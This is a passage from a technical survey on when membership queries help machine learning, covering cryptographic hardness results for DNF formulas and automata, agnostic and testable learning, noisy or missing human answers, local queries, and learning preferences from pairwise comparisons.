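One earlier lower bound, for learners that must output a DNF formula, assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that hypothesis in October, so the bound has lost its basis. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the OpenAI algorithm is just an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so learners gain nothing from it in practice.

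### When all inputs are equally likely

Vardi's result doesn't cover the uniform distribution, under which every combination of features is equally common. Kushilevitz and Mansour showed that trees are learnable under this distribution with membership queries alone, in time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε. Their method searches for parities with large advantages, as Goldreich and Levin did, and predicts with a weighted vote of the parities it finds.

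This works because, for a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the advantages add up to at most s. If an input reaches a leaf after d checks, the rule "the input reaches this leaf" is a combination of 2ᵈ parities, each with weight 1/2ᵈ in absolute value, so each leaf adds at most 1 to the total. The learner can ignore every parity whose advantage is below ε/s, because the squares of the ignored advantages add up to at most ε. At most s²/ε parities remain. For a tree with ten leaves and an error of 10 percent, that is 1,000 parities, regardless of the number of features.

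For a DNF formula, this total can be far too large for the method to work. Jackson's 1997 algorithm relies on the weaker fact that some parity always has an advantage of at least about 1/(2s) on a formula with s terms. The learner finds such a parity, gives more weight to the inputs the parity misclassifies, and searches again. The fact still holds after reweighting, so each round produces another parity that does somewhat better than chance. A technique called *boosting* combines these parities into an accurate rule. The total time is polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

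The best result Servedio gives for random examples under the uniform distribution is an algorithm that learns formulas with polynomially many terms in time n^O(log(n/ε)). Long terms hardly ever matter, since a random input satisfies a term with 20 conditions about once in a million draws. The learner can therefore consider only terms of length around log₂(n/ε), but it has to consider all of them. With n = 100 features and an error of ε = 1 percent, this length is about 13, and there are more than 10¹⁹ such terms. The number of examples needed is only polynomial. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (Chatterjee, February 2026) reported that membership queries were still the only known way for a non-quantum computer to learn DNF formulas efficiently under this distribution.

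## When hard computation cancels the benefit

Jackson's algorithm learns DNF formulas efficiently only when all inputs are equally likely. If the inputs can follow any distribution, membership queries probably don't help an efficient learner with DNF formulas. The evidence comes from *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), in which Angluin and Kharitonov showed how to use cryptography to disguise a rule so that a learner can predict the answer to every question it makes up.

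### Signed inputs

The disguise uses *digital signatures*. A signature is a string attached to a message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but someone without the secret key can't sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Suppose a manufacturer signs every offer it sends out, and a customer refuses all offers without a valid signature. A shop can watch which signed offers the customer accepts. It can't sign an offer it makes up, so the customer refuses that offer however attractive the goods are. If it copies a signed offer it has already seen, it gets an answer it already has.

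To show that this defeats every efficient learner, Angluin and Kharitonov work with CNF formulas, which are ANDs of ORs. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns a CNF formula into a DNF formula, so the result covers both. The proof converts any learner that uses queries into one that doesn't:

1. Start with any CNF formula over inputs x. Build a larger formula whose inputs also contain a signature and a written record of the computation that checks it. The larger formula accepts only if the original formula accepts x, the signature is valid for x and the record is correct. (The record is there because a short CNF formula can easily check that each step follows from the one before.)
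2. Suppose an efficient learner can predict the larger formulas with membership queries. A second learner, which has only random examples of the original formula, generates its own pair of keys. It signs each example, adds the record and passes the result to the first learner with the example's label. It does the same with the input whose label it has to predict.
3. When the first learner asks about an input, the second learner checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, it answers "no". If the signature is valid and x comes from an earlier example, it repeats that example's label. Both answers are correct.
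4. In the only remaining case, the first learner has produced a valid signature for an x that nobody signed, which is a forgery. This can happen only very rarely, or the learner would break the signature scheme.

The second learner therefore predicts almost as well as the first, without asking the customer anything.

Secure signatures exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The theorem assumes one-way functions that even polynomial-size circuits can't invert. Under this assumption, either DNF formulas can be predicted in polynomial time without membership queries, or they can't be predicted in polynomial time even with them. The learner may use any prediction method and needn't produce a DNF formula. The first alternative covers formulas of polynomial size and distributions that a polynomial-size circuit can generate, because the proof builds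 both into the forger.

The theorem leaves open which alternative is true, but much evidence supports the second. Vardi lists earlier work showing that DNF formulas are hard to learn from random examples under any of several assumptions. One is that no efficient algorithm can certify that typical random K-SAT formulas have no solution, and another is that noisy parity stays hard when each equation involves only a few variables. Vardi proves the same hardness under a strong form of the learning-with-errors assumption. Any one of these assumptions, together with the existence of one-way functions, implies that DNF formulas are hard to learn even with queries.

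These results are consistent with Jackson's algorithm, because a random string almost never contains a valid signature. When all strings are equally likely, a learner can predict "no" on every input to a signed CNF formula and almost always be right. The hard distributions assign probability only to signed inputs, which the learner can't generate. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNF formulas when the learner can draw inputs from the distribution on its own.

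### Classes that are hard even with queries

For richer classes, Angluin and Kharitonov remove the "either/or" by using encryption instead of signatures. The rule to learn now labels an encrypted one-bit message "yes" if it decrypts to 1. Random labelled examples don't help, since anyone can make them by encrypting random bits with the public key. With a membership query, the learner in effect asks the holder of the secret key to decrypt a message the learner chooses. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack and have built schemes to withstand it. An efficient learner with queries would break such a scheme, so every class that can express its decryption rule is hard to learn even with queries.

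The result needs only one of three assumptions: that it is infeasible to invert RSA encryption, to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4), or to recognize perfect squares modulo a composite number. Under any of these, the following are hard to predict even with membership queries:

- Boolean formulas, including those in which each variable appears at most three times
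- threshold circuits of some constant depth
- unions and intersections of finite automata, and automata that can move back and forth over the string
- nondeterministic automata, which accept if any of several possible paths leads to acceptance
- context-free grammars

Some of these classes are close to ones that queries make easy to learn. For example, L\* learns a single automaton, and another algorithm learns formulas in which each variable appears once. L\* also depends on being able to query any string. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that if the learner may ask only about strings in a restricted set, automata can become hard to learn as well, under the same assumptions.

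Nobody has proved any of the three assumptions, or that one-way functions exist. A proof of any of these would also show that P ≠ NP, which Quanta Magazine still described as open in December 2026. A large quantum computer could solve all three number problems with Shor's factoring algorithm, so the hardness results based on them apply only to learners that run on ordinary computers.

*On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (Attias, Reyzin and colleagues, 2025) extends the signature result to regular expressions, which programmers use to describe strings by choice, sequence and repetition. Any DNF formula translates into a short regular expression. For example, if four bits stand for delivery, installation, warranty and training, in that order, the term "delivery and training but no warranty" becomes 1(0|1)01. An efficient learner for regular expressions would therefore also learn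 DNF formulas. This makes regular expressions hard to learn with queries if one-way functions exist and one of the assumptions that make DNF formulas hard to learn holds.

Regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same sets of strings, but converting an expression into an automaton can make it exponentially larger. The running time of L\* grows with the size of the automaton, so whether a rule can be learned efficiently depends on whether it is short as an automaton or only as an expression.

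Regular expressions that may also use intersection or complement can express any Boolean formula with little extra length. Kharitonov showed in 1993 that Boolean formulas are hard to learn with membership queries even when all inputs are equally likely, again under the three number-theoretic assumptions, so these extended expressions are hard to learn too. In the table, "hard" always depends on an assumption, and the learner may output any kind of rule.

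| Rule to learn | Random examples, any distribution | With queries, any distribution | With queries, all inputs equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | hard | learnable | learnable |
| Decision tree | hard | learnable | learnable |
| DNF formula | hard | hard | learnable |
| Regular expression | hard | hard | open |
| Nondeterministic automaton | hard | hard | open |
| Boolean formula | hard | hard | hard |
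| Regular expression with intersection or complement | hard | hard | hard |

### Agnostic learning over all distributions

The table assumes that some rule in the class fits every label. Without that assumption, in the agnostic case, the second column would never improve on the first. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, proved without relying on any unproved assumption that if an efficient algorithm with membership queries can learn a class agnostically under every distribution, then so can an efficient algorithm without them.

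To prove this, suppose the shop collects a sample of offers with the customer's answers. If the same offer appears with both answers, the shop discards such pairs, because every rule gets exactly half of them right. It then imagines a customer who gives the recorded answers on the remaining offers and says "yes" to everything else. It also imagines a stream in which only those recorded offers occur, all equally often. The shop runs the query algorithm on this imaginary customer and stream, and it can answer every question itself, so the real customer never has to answer a made-up one. The algorithm must find a nearly optimal rule, because its guarantee covers every distribution and every pattern of answers. If the sample is large enough, a rule that is nearly optimal on it is also nearly optimal for the real customer.

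In the realizable case this fails, because the imaginary customer may not fit any rule in the class, and the algorithm then has no guarantee. So queries can still help with automata and decision trees. Feldman's theorem also covers only computing time, up to polynomial factors. Hanneke showed that a learner that chooses its questions can still use fewer labels in the agnostic case.

The proof also fails if the algorithm works for only one distribution. An algorithm designed for evenly spread offers has no guarantee on a stream that contains only a few thousand recorded offers. Feldman showed that if one-way functions exist and all inputs are equally likely, some classes can be efficiently learned agnostically with queries, while no efficient learner with only random examples can do noticeably better than guessing. An unconditional proof of this gap would imply P ≠ NP.

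In the realizable case, such a class is easy to construct. The rule's description can be written into the labels of a few reserved inputs, which a learner can query but will almost never see in random examples. An agnostic learner can't rely on this, because wrong answers on those few inputs would destroy the description while hardly changing the error rate. Feldman therefore spreads the description over nearly all inputs. Each input has two main parts, z and x. The label is a parity of x, flipped for about half the values of z in a pattern that looks random to anyone without a secret key. In random examples z is almost always new, so the labels look like coin tosses. A learner with queries can keep z fixed and vary x, so that all the labels are flipped or none are. It can then recover the parity with Goldreich and Levin's method, even if many answers are wrong.

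The learner can work out from the parity which features matter, but it can't predict labels without the key to the flipping pattern. Feldman divides the inputs into p equal blocks, each with its own key, and each block's parity encodes the keys of all earlier blocks. The learner looks for the last block whose parity it can recover despite the wrong answers, then uses the encoded keys to reconstruct the rule on every earlier block. On later blocks, even the best rule in the class does little better than guessing. The learner therefore does much worse than the best rule only on the block whose parity it recovered, which contains 1/p of the inputs. This means the method works for any ε of at least 1/p, where p is fixed in advance.

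Karchmer (2023), in *Agnostic Membership Query Learning with Nontrivial Savings*, covers some cases between learning under one distribution and learning under all of them. The input features are divided into several blocks that are independent of each other. Each block may have any distribution, and the learner needn't know it. With two blocks, queries allow agnostic learning of certain circuits in about 2^(n/2) time instead of 2ⁿ. Karchmer notes that if the method worked for all distributions, Feldman's theorem would make the queries unnecessary.

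### Testing the assumption about the distribution

A designer who relies on a distribution-specific method may want a warning when its assumption about the distribution is false. A *testable learner* is an agnostic learner that may reject the data instead of producing a rule. When the assumption is true, it may reject only with small probability. Any rule it produces must have error within ε of the best in the class, whatever the distribution is.

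This guarantee removes most of the speed-up from queries. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved, again unconditionally, that if a testable learner with queries takes time t under a sufficiently spread-out distribution, an ordinary agnostic learner can learn from random examples in time polynomial in t.

As in Feldman's proof, the learner's queries get meaningless answers. Suppose we want to know whether a set of labels follows some rule in the class or is pure noise. For simplicity, we assume that every rule in the class accepts half of all inputs. We toss a coin for each input, keep only the examples whose label matches the coin, and run the testable learner on these. If it queries some other input, we toss a coin for the answer.

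If the labels are noise, each example survives with probability one half, so the surviving inputs still follow the assumed distribution. The learner must then produce a rule, which will be wrong on about half of fresh surviving examples. If the labels follow a rule in the class, the surviving inputs may have an unusual distribution. The learner can reject them, but any rule it produces must be accurate. A rejection or a low error therefore indicates a real pattern. Earlier work showed that anyone who can efficiently tell patterns from noise can also learn agnostically from random examples.

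With queries and evenly distributed inputs, a learner can find a junta, a rule that depends on only k of n features, in time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. But if noisy parity with k relevant features is as hard as researchers believe, a testable learner needs time that grows like n raised to a multiple of k, even with queries. For ten relevant features out of 1,000, the learner would have to do something like try every set of ten.

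Lange and Qiao compare testable learners that use queries with ordinary learners that use random examples. They conjecture that queries also give at most a polynomial speed-up over testable learners that use random examples, but this remains unproved. It would be a stronger result than the comparison with ordinary learners, because testing can greatly increase the number of examples needed. For monotone rules, a testable learner needs a number of random examples exponential in n, while an ordinary agnostic learner needs a number exponential in only about √n.

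Queries can still improve what a testable learner outputs. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, use them to obtain *proper* learners, whose output must belong to the class. Their method draws its own inputs from the assumed distribution, asks for their labels and finds a good rule. It then tests whether the real inputs are similar enough for the rule to work on them. For halfspaces and decision trees, the method takes about as long as earlier testable learners, which could output rules outside the class. Without queries, it guarantees only that the error is at most three times the best possible, plus ε.

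### Decision trees that must be small

The form of the output matters even more for decision trees under arbitrary distributions. With queries, a learner can predict as well as a tree in polynomial time if it may output another form, such as a three-layer formula. A designer who wants a tree that people can read needs a small one, and finding it is NP-hard. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved this for learners that must output a tree no larger than the smallest correct one. The result holds even if the tree may err on some small constant fraction of inputs.

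In a simplified version of the proof, a customer accepts a bundle only if it contains exactly two items and those two match. Anyone with the list of matching pairs can answer every membership query immediately. But the size of the smallest tree depends on the size of the smallest set that includes at least one item from every matching pair, and finding that set is the NP-hard vertex cover problem. The full proof pads the rule so that differences in the size of this set dominate the size of the tree.

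The problem stays hard even if the learner starts with a complete description of the rule. Queries can't help such a learner, because the description already determines every answer. This obstacle differs from the signatures, which hide information the learner needs.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, showed that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may be twice the optimal size, or any other constant multiple of it. The proof combines several independent copies of a hard rule into one that accepts when an odd number of the copies accept, which multiplies the gap between small and large trees. For a target with s leaves, the n^O(log s) method for random examples outputs a tree that may have about n^O(log s) leaves. For 100 features and a target with 32 leaves, that is on the order of 10 billion leaves, ignoring constants.

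These results assume that NP ≠ RP, meaning that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm solves every NP problem. Servedio instead describes the 2023 result as depending on the exponential-time hardness of satisfiability. The result still holds after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, because a polynomial-time learner would still give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability. But the 2023 paper also suggested that even a subexponential-time learner was unlikely, and that suggestion has lost its main support. Some of the strongest lower bounds for learning small trees from random examples have also lost their main support, because they assumed the same hypothesis.

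If all inputs are equally likely, queries help even when the output must be a tree. A 2022 algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan finds one in time poly(n) · s^O(log log s), which is only slightly more than polynomial.

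## Questions that people cannot answer reliably

The results so far mostly assume that a respondent can label an invented input as well as a natural one, which a computer can do but people often can't. In 1990, Baum and Lang generated neural networks at random and tried to learn them with membership queries, which a computer answered by running the true network. They also tried backpropagation, the standard training method, which uses only labelled examples. On networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, it ran for 150 hours and still fit only 90 percent of its training data. The query method didn't have this problem.

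In 1992, Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the questions. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the attempt failed because the questions were too hard. To find where the label changes, the learner starts with an image of a 5 and an image of a 7, queries the image halfway between them, and keeps halving the remaining distance. Blending two digits pixel by pixel gives a blur with traces of both, and people labelled such blurs very inconsistently.

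These images are hard to label partly because nobody would write them and partly because they lie near the boundary between the two digits. A learner that selects from natural inputs avoids these blurred images, but it still looks for inputs near the boundary, such as a sloppy 5 that could pass for a 7. As the search gets closer to the boundary, the most informative inputs tend to be those people disagree about.

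### What wrong answers cost a binary search

Suppose each answer about the price limit has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An ordinary binary search never checks an answer, so it ends in the right interval only if all ten answers are correct, which happens 35 percent of the time.

A more careful learner keeps a probability for each of the 1,024 intervals where the limit might lie. It asks about the price that has half of the total probability on each side. It then multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer points to by 0.9 and the others by 0.1, and rescales them to add up to 1. A correct answer therefore multiplies the true interval's probability by 1.8, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2. Measured in doublings, the average gain per answer is

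0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53.

An answer that is always correct would gain exactly 1 bit. The true interval starts with probability 1/1,024, which must double ten times to reach 1, so the learner needs about 10/0.53, or 19, questions, plus a few more to be confident of the result. Information theory shows that no method can get more than 0.53 bits from each of these answers. The number of questions needed rises steeply with the error rate.

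| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Questions for 10 bits | Success of an ordinary ten-question search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 | 3% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 | 0.6% |

A simpler method repeats each question until one answer leads the other by three. At a 10 percent error rate, it needs about 37 questions on average and finds the right interval 98.6 percent of the time.

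Real error rates depend on the question. Suppose the customer's limit shifts a little each time they answer, with a standard deviation of 0.02. They almost never err on a price 0.1 away from their average limit, but they err 31 percent of the time at 0.01 and 48 percent of the time at 0.001. The last few questions of a binary search use prices close to the limit, so the answers provide almost no information.

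With this customer, the shop needs about 25 well-placed questions to estimate the average limit to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, and about 2,500 to estimate it to within 0.001. With random offers, it would need about 440 and 44,000. Choosing the questions reduces the number by a factor of about 18 in both cases, so the saving is no longer exponential.

The shop has little reason to ask the 2,500 questions, though. If its guess is off by 0.01, it mispredicts only about 0.2 percent more offers than if it knew the average limit exactly, because the customer accepts offers between the guess and the average limit almost as often as they refuse them. The shop can stop once it knows the limit about as precisely as the customer does.

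### When the mistake stays the same

Repeating a question does not help when the respondent gives the same wrong answer every time. Angluin and colleagues call such errors *persistent*. Persistent errors are at least as hard to handle as independent ones, since a learner facing independent errors can make them persistent by remembering the first answer to each question and reusing it.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible prices and the customer has a fixed answer to each, but a random 10 percent of the answers are wrong. Even if the shop asks about every price, there is a 21 percent chance that some other limit fits the answers better than the true one. For example, if the customer wrongly accepts the first price above the limit, a limit one step higher fits the answers better, because the two limits disagree only about that price. The shop can't be sure of finding the exact limit, but it can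 still predict well because the best-fitting limit is usually within a step or two of the true one.

The learner has to ask different questions that bear on the same fact. The method for noisy parity did this by testing each feature on many different inputs. Angluin and colleagues cite a similar result by Ron and Rubinfeld, who showed that finite automata can be learned despite a high rate of random persistent errors if all inputs are equally likely and a small prediction error is acceptable.

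This also fails if the mistakes have a common cause. A customer who forgets about the delivery charge may answer every question as if their limit were 0.05 higher than it is. Their answers are consistent with each other, so asking more questions about prices will not reveal the mistake.

### Missing and malicious answers

If a respondent may say "I don't know", the learner at least finds out which answers it can't rely on. Angluin and colleagues study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which inputs get no answer. They let the final rule label those inputs either way, reasoning that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the rule labels it.

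Their method for monotone DNF formulas extends the one that removes extras from an accepted package. Suppose a customer accepts any package that includes delivery (A) and installation (B), and the shop also sells a warranty (C) and training (D).

| Question | Answer | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD? | yes | Start removing extras |
| BCD? | no | Keep A |
| ACD? | no | Keep B |
| ABD? | yes | Leave out C |
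| AB? | don't know | Keep both AB and ABD as candidates |
| ABC? | yes | Drop ABD, since it doesn't explain this answer |

If the customer had refused ABC, the learner would have dropped AB instead, because adding extras never turns a "yes" into a "no". The last step assumes that the formula has a single term. If it has several, the learner puts all the remaining candidates into its rule and relies on equivalence queries to correct it.

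With m terms, n extras and ℓ missing answers, this takes at most n(m + ℓ) membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries. For 20 terms and 100 extras, ten missing answers raise the maximum number of membership queries from 2,000 to 3,000, but the maximum number of equivalence queries stays at 21.

Missing answers add more questions if the learner has no equivalence queries. Suppose the customer insists on 98 of the 100 extras but says "I don't know" to 101 packages, namely the full package and every package that lacks just one extra. The learner may then need 4,949 further questions to find the two extras the customer can do without. If the customer always answered, 101 questions would be enough.

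Angluin and colleagues also allow answers that are wrong without warning. Their learner records every counterexample it gets from an equivalence query and checks them before it asks the customer. If the customer has refused a package in a counterexample, the learner can infer that they would refuse every smaller package too. When a counterexample contradicts a term in the rule, the learner permanently deletes the term. The running time is polynomial in the size of the formula and the number of wrong answers. A more general method gives the same kind of guarantee for finite automata and decision trees.

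Both guarantees assume that the equivalence queries get correct answers. A shop that replaces these queries with random offers has to trust the customer's answers about them. This is more reasonable than trusting answers about invented offers, but the customer can still be wrong. The guarantees also suit a respondent with a few isolated gaps better than one who is vague about a whole region. After an "I don't know", the learner moves on to the smaller packages just below, and in a vague region it could go through an enormous number of packages before it gets a clear answer.

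People may also become able to answer a question later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* cites earlier experiments in which people skipped difficult items until they had seen enough to decide how to label them. It proves that active learning still works with such people but needs more queries, and the number of extra queries depends on when they become able to answer.

### Small changes to real examples

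A learner can keep its questions natural by making only small changes to real inputs. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2018) calls a query *r-local* if it differs from some example in the learner's random sample in at most r features. With r = 0 the learner has only its random examples, and with r equal to the number of features it can ask about any input. In the paper's example of medical records, a doctor might be unable to interpret a record invented by a program, but could probably judge a real patient's record with a few entries changed.

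Changing on the order of log n of the n features is provably enough for several classes. For 100 features, log₂ n is about 7, though the theorems leave out constants.

- A learner can find decision trees of polynomial size in polynomial time if the features are independent and none of them is nearly always or nearly never present.
- It can learn any rule that is a sum of a few products of features, which includes all trees of depth about log n. This holds for every *locally smooth* distribution, meaning that changing one feature never changes an input's probability by more than a constant factor.
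- It can learn DNF formulas in time n^O(log log n), slightly more than polynomial, if all inputs are equally likely.

For sums of products, the learner tests whether a group of features appears together in some product. To test delivery and installation, it takes a real package and asks about four versions: with both, with only delivery, with only installation and with neither. It counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, then computes

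both − delivery only − installation only + neither.

Every product that doesn't contain both features cancels out, so a nonzero result means that some product contains both. The learner repeats this on many packages and adds one feature at a time to the groups that pass. A group of seven features requires 128 versions of each package, each differing from the original in at most seven places. The learner can ignore larger products because they rarely equal 1 under a locally smooth distribution. When the rule gives yes-or-no labels, the method can also handle random persistent errors.

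Without the assumption about the distribution, local queries help much less. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) proves that even with n^0.99 changes, local queries can't make DNF formulas or automata efficiently learnable unless random examples alone are already enough. For DNF formulas, a simple construction shows why. Suppose an order form lists every extra eleven times, and the customer accepts any form on which the copies disagree. On real forms the copies always agree. If the learner changes between one and ten boxes on a real form, some copies must disagree, so it already knows the answer is "yes". The customer's rule for these forms is still a DNF formula, though a longer one. If the number of changes stays constant as n grows, local queries also can't help with agnostic learning, even when all inputs are equally likely.

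The same paper describes a case where changing one feature at a time is enough under any distribution. An accepted package is an *evident example* of a term if it satisfies only that term and no single change would make it satisfy another term instead. The learner flips each feature of the package in turn, and the features whose flips change the answer from "yes" to "no" are exactly the ones in the term. For 100 features, this takes 100 questions per package. Some packages aren't evident examples and produce false terms, which the learner removes by checking them against a second random sample. The method works if at least 1/n of the packages that satisfy each term are evident examples of it. Without queries, this problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, which is infeasible by Vardi's result if its assumption about learning with errors holds.

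None of these theorems measures how well people answer local questions. An input with small changes is still recognizable, but it may be close to the boundary. If changing one entry in a patient's record changes the diagnosis, both versions are borderline cases, and the doctor may be unsure about each.

### Comparisons that people can judge

A designer can also predict which questions will get reliable answers and choose among those. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions of the form "Do you prefer p or q?" Its method, Info-Synth, represents each option as a point in space and assumes that the user prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal point.

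Many earlier models assume that answers become more reliable the further apart the two options are. Nadagouda and colleagues assume instead that people judge large distances less precisely. If D_p and D_q are the squared distances from the ideal point to the two options, the user prefers p with probability

Φ( (D_q − D_p) / (σ₀ √(D_q² + D_p²)) ),

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. As an example, take a customer whose ideal room temperature is 21 degrees, with σ₀ = 0.3 and the logistic curve for Φ.

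| Choice offered | Chance that the customer picks the warmer room |
|---|---|
| 19.9 or 20.1 degrees | 71% |
| 19 or 21 degrees | 97% |
| 10 or 30 degrees | 71% |

The warmer room is closer to the ideal in every row. The customer often chooses wrongly in the first row because the two rooms are nearly identical, and in the last row because both are so far from what they want.

Info-Synth chooses the pair with the highest *mutual information*, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the ideal point. The best question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the customer can easily give. An image that blurs a 5 and a 7 together scores badly because the person is as unsure of the answer as the learner.

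The method centers the pair of options on its current estimate of the ideal point and separates them along the direction where that estimate is least certain. It then searches for the best spacing, starting from the overall size of the uncertainty. If the estimate is 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, the search starts from 19 and 21 degrees. The options move closer together as the learner becomes more certain.

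This last step exposes a weakness in the model. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so the model sets no limit on how small a difference a person can notice. It predicts that a customer whose ideal is 20.001 degrees will choose correctly between 19.999 and 20.001 degrees 97 percent of the time. A practical version would need a minimum spacing.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, on recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and on settings for a simulated robot. With simulated users in four dimensions, it estimated the ideal point better than an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy (σ₀ = 0.1) and about equally well when they were nearly noiseless. For the Reddit summaries, the learner could ask only about pairs that users had already compared, such as the 1,874 comparisons by one user. It was about as accurate there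 as a method that evaluates every available pair, but chose each question much faster. In the robot tests, where a program gave the answers, it had the lowest tracking error. The tests show that the method saves computation and works well when its model of the respondent is right, but they don't show that people find its questions easier, because no person answered a newly invented one.

### Invented scenes and sentences

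Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, did put invented questions to people. CRED is a method for teaching a robot which routes a person prefers. Each question shows two routes through a scene and asks which is better. The learner assumes that the person scores a route by a weighted sum of features, such as its length and the distance it covers on grass or asphalt. (Guarantees for recovering such weights are a separate matter, covered in the next section.)

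To make a question, CRED draws several sets of weights from its current belief distribution and computes the best route for each. It then picks the pair of routes that would make the most informative comparison. It also searches over scenes, for example by changing the surface of a road or moving objects on a table, because some preferences never show up in a fixed scene. If no available route crosses grass, the person's answers can't show whether they mind grass.

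In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. In one task a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other a delivery robot crossed a town. One comparison method showed random routes in random scenes, and the other showed routes based on the learner's current best guess, with some random variation. Tung and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned scores and the true ones. The table gives medians.

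| Measure | CRED | Random routes and scenes | Best guess with variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The accuracy differences were statistically significant, except for the one between CRED and random routes in the table task. The delivery task also shows why tests with simulated users can mislead. In simulation, random routes in random scenes held their own against CRED on this task, but with people they did clearly worse. Tung and colleagues found that people had more trouble interpreting the random routes, which didn't have to reach the goal. Every CRED route is the best one for some set of preferences, so it at least looks purposeful. (The simulations also ran for more than six questions, which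 may explain part of the difference.)

To measure accuracy, the study assigned participants preferences, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics or keeping the delivery robot off asphalt. It therefore shows that people can apply a clear preference to CRED's questions. People who are still working out what they want may find the same questions harder.

Generative models can also make other kinds of invented questions more natural. Some image methods generate a row of realistic pictures that gradually changes from one class to another, and the person marks where the change happens, so one answer replaces a binary search. For text, *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis* used a model to write new sentences, which a human annotator labelled by sentiment. For the same annotation time, this approach could work better than other ways of choosing questions.

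Language models can now write questions that read naturally, which removes much of the problem that Lang and Baum ran into. But borderline cases are still hard to label, however well they are written. For example, a review that praises the food and complains about the service is not clearly positive or negative. A designer who uses a language model to write the questions still has to estimate which ones the respondent can answer, and should accept "I don't know" for the rest.

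## Learning what someone values from comparisons

People can often say which of two offers they prefer even when they can't say what an offer is worth to them. CRED and Info-Synth both rely on this, and CRED also assumes that people score each option by a weighted sum of its features. Under that assumption, every comparison is a membership query about a halfspace, so much of the theory of halfspaces applies.

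Suppose a shop scores each offer from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on five attributes: price, delivery, warranty, installation and financing. A customer with weights w values an offer x at w·x, the weighted sum of its scores, and prefers x to y if w·x is greater than w·y. The answer to "do you prefer x or y?" is therefore the sign of w·(x − y), which is the label that a halfspace with weights w gives to the point x − y. A shop that can choose both offers freely can make x − y point in any direction, just as a learner with membership queries can ask about any input.

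The boundary of this halfspace passes through the origin, because the customer has no preference between two identical offers. The shop therefore doesn't have to search for a first "yes", which took the most queries when learning halfspaces with an offset. If the customer prefers y to x, swapping the two offers gives a "yes". The shop can learn only the relative sizes of the weights, since doubling all of them changes no choice. By convention, the weights here add up to 1. None is negative, because a higher score is never worse.

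### Predicting choices without knowing the weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between predicting the person's choices on future pairs and recovering the weights. Prediction is easier. With random pairs and error-free answers, it takes about (m + log(1/δ))/ε labelled pairs for m attributes, the usual number for learning a halfspace from random examples. For five attributes, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 800 pairs, ignoring constant factors.

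But even 800 million pairs may reveal nothing about the weights. Ge and colleagues prove this with a distribution in which one offer in each pair beats the other on every attribute. The customer always picks the better offer, so the shop can predict every choice without knowing the weights. A customer who cares only about price gives the same answers as one who cares only about delivery, and any estimate of the weights must be at least 0.7 away from one of the two.

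The problem can also affect a single trade-off. Suppose the shop sells fast delivery and a long warranty only as a premium package, so that the options in every recorded pair differ by the same amount in delivery score as in warranty score. The customer's choices then depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 0.4, the weights could be 0.3 for delivery and 0.1 for the warranty, or the reverse, and the shop can't tell which from any number of recorded choices. If it guesses wrong and later sells the two separately, it will mispredict every choice between an improvement in delivery and an equal improvement in the warranty. The shop could learn which matters more with one invented question, by asking the customer to choose between fast delivery without the long warranty and the long warranty without fast delivery.

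Wrong weights matter when someone uses them to design new offers, because the best offer under those weights may combine attributes in a way that no recorded pair did. They do no harm as long as future offers resemble the recorded ones.

### What noise reveals and hides

Wrong answers can make the weights easier to find. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a person chooses an option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)), a logistic function of its advantage in value v. Suppose one offer beats another by a full point on price and by almost nothing on the other attributes. A customer who never errs always picks it, so the shop can't learn how large the weight on price is. If a customer who sometimes errs picks it 67 percent of the time, the weight on price must be about 0.7.

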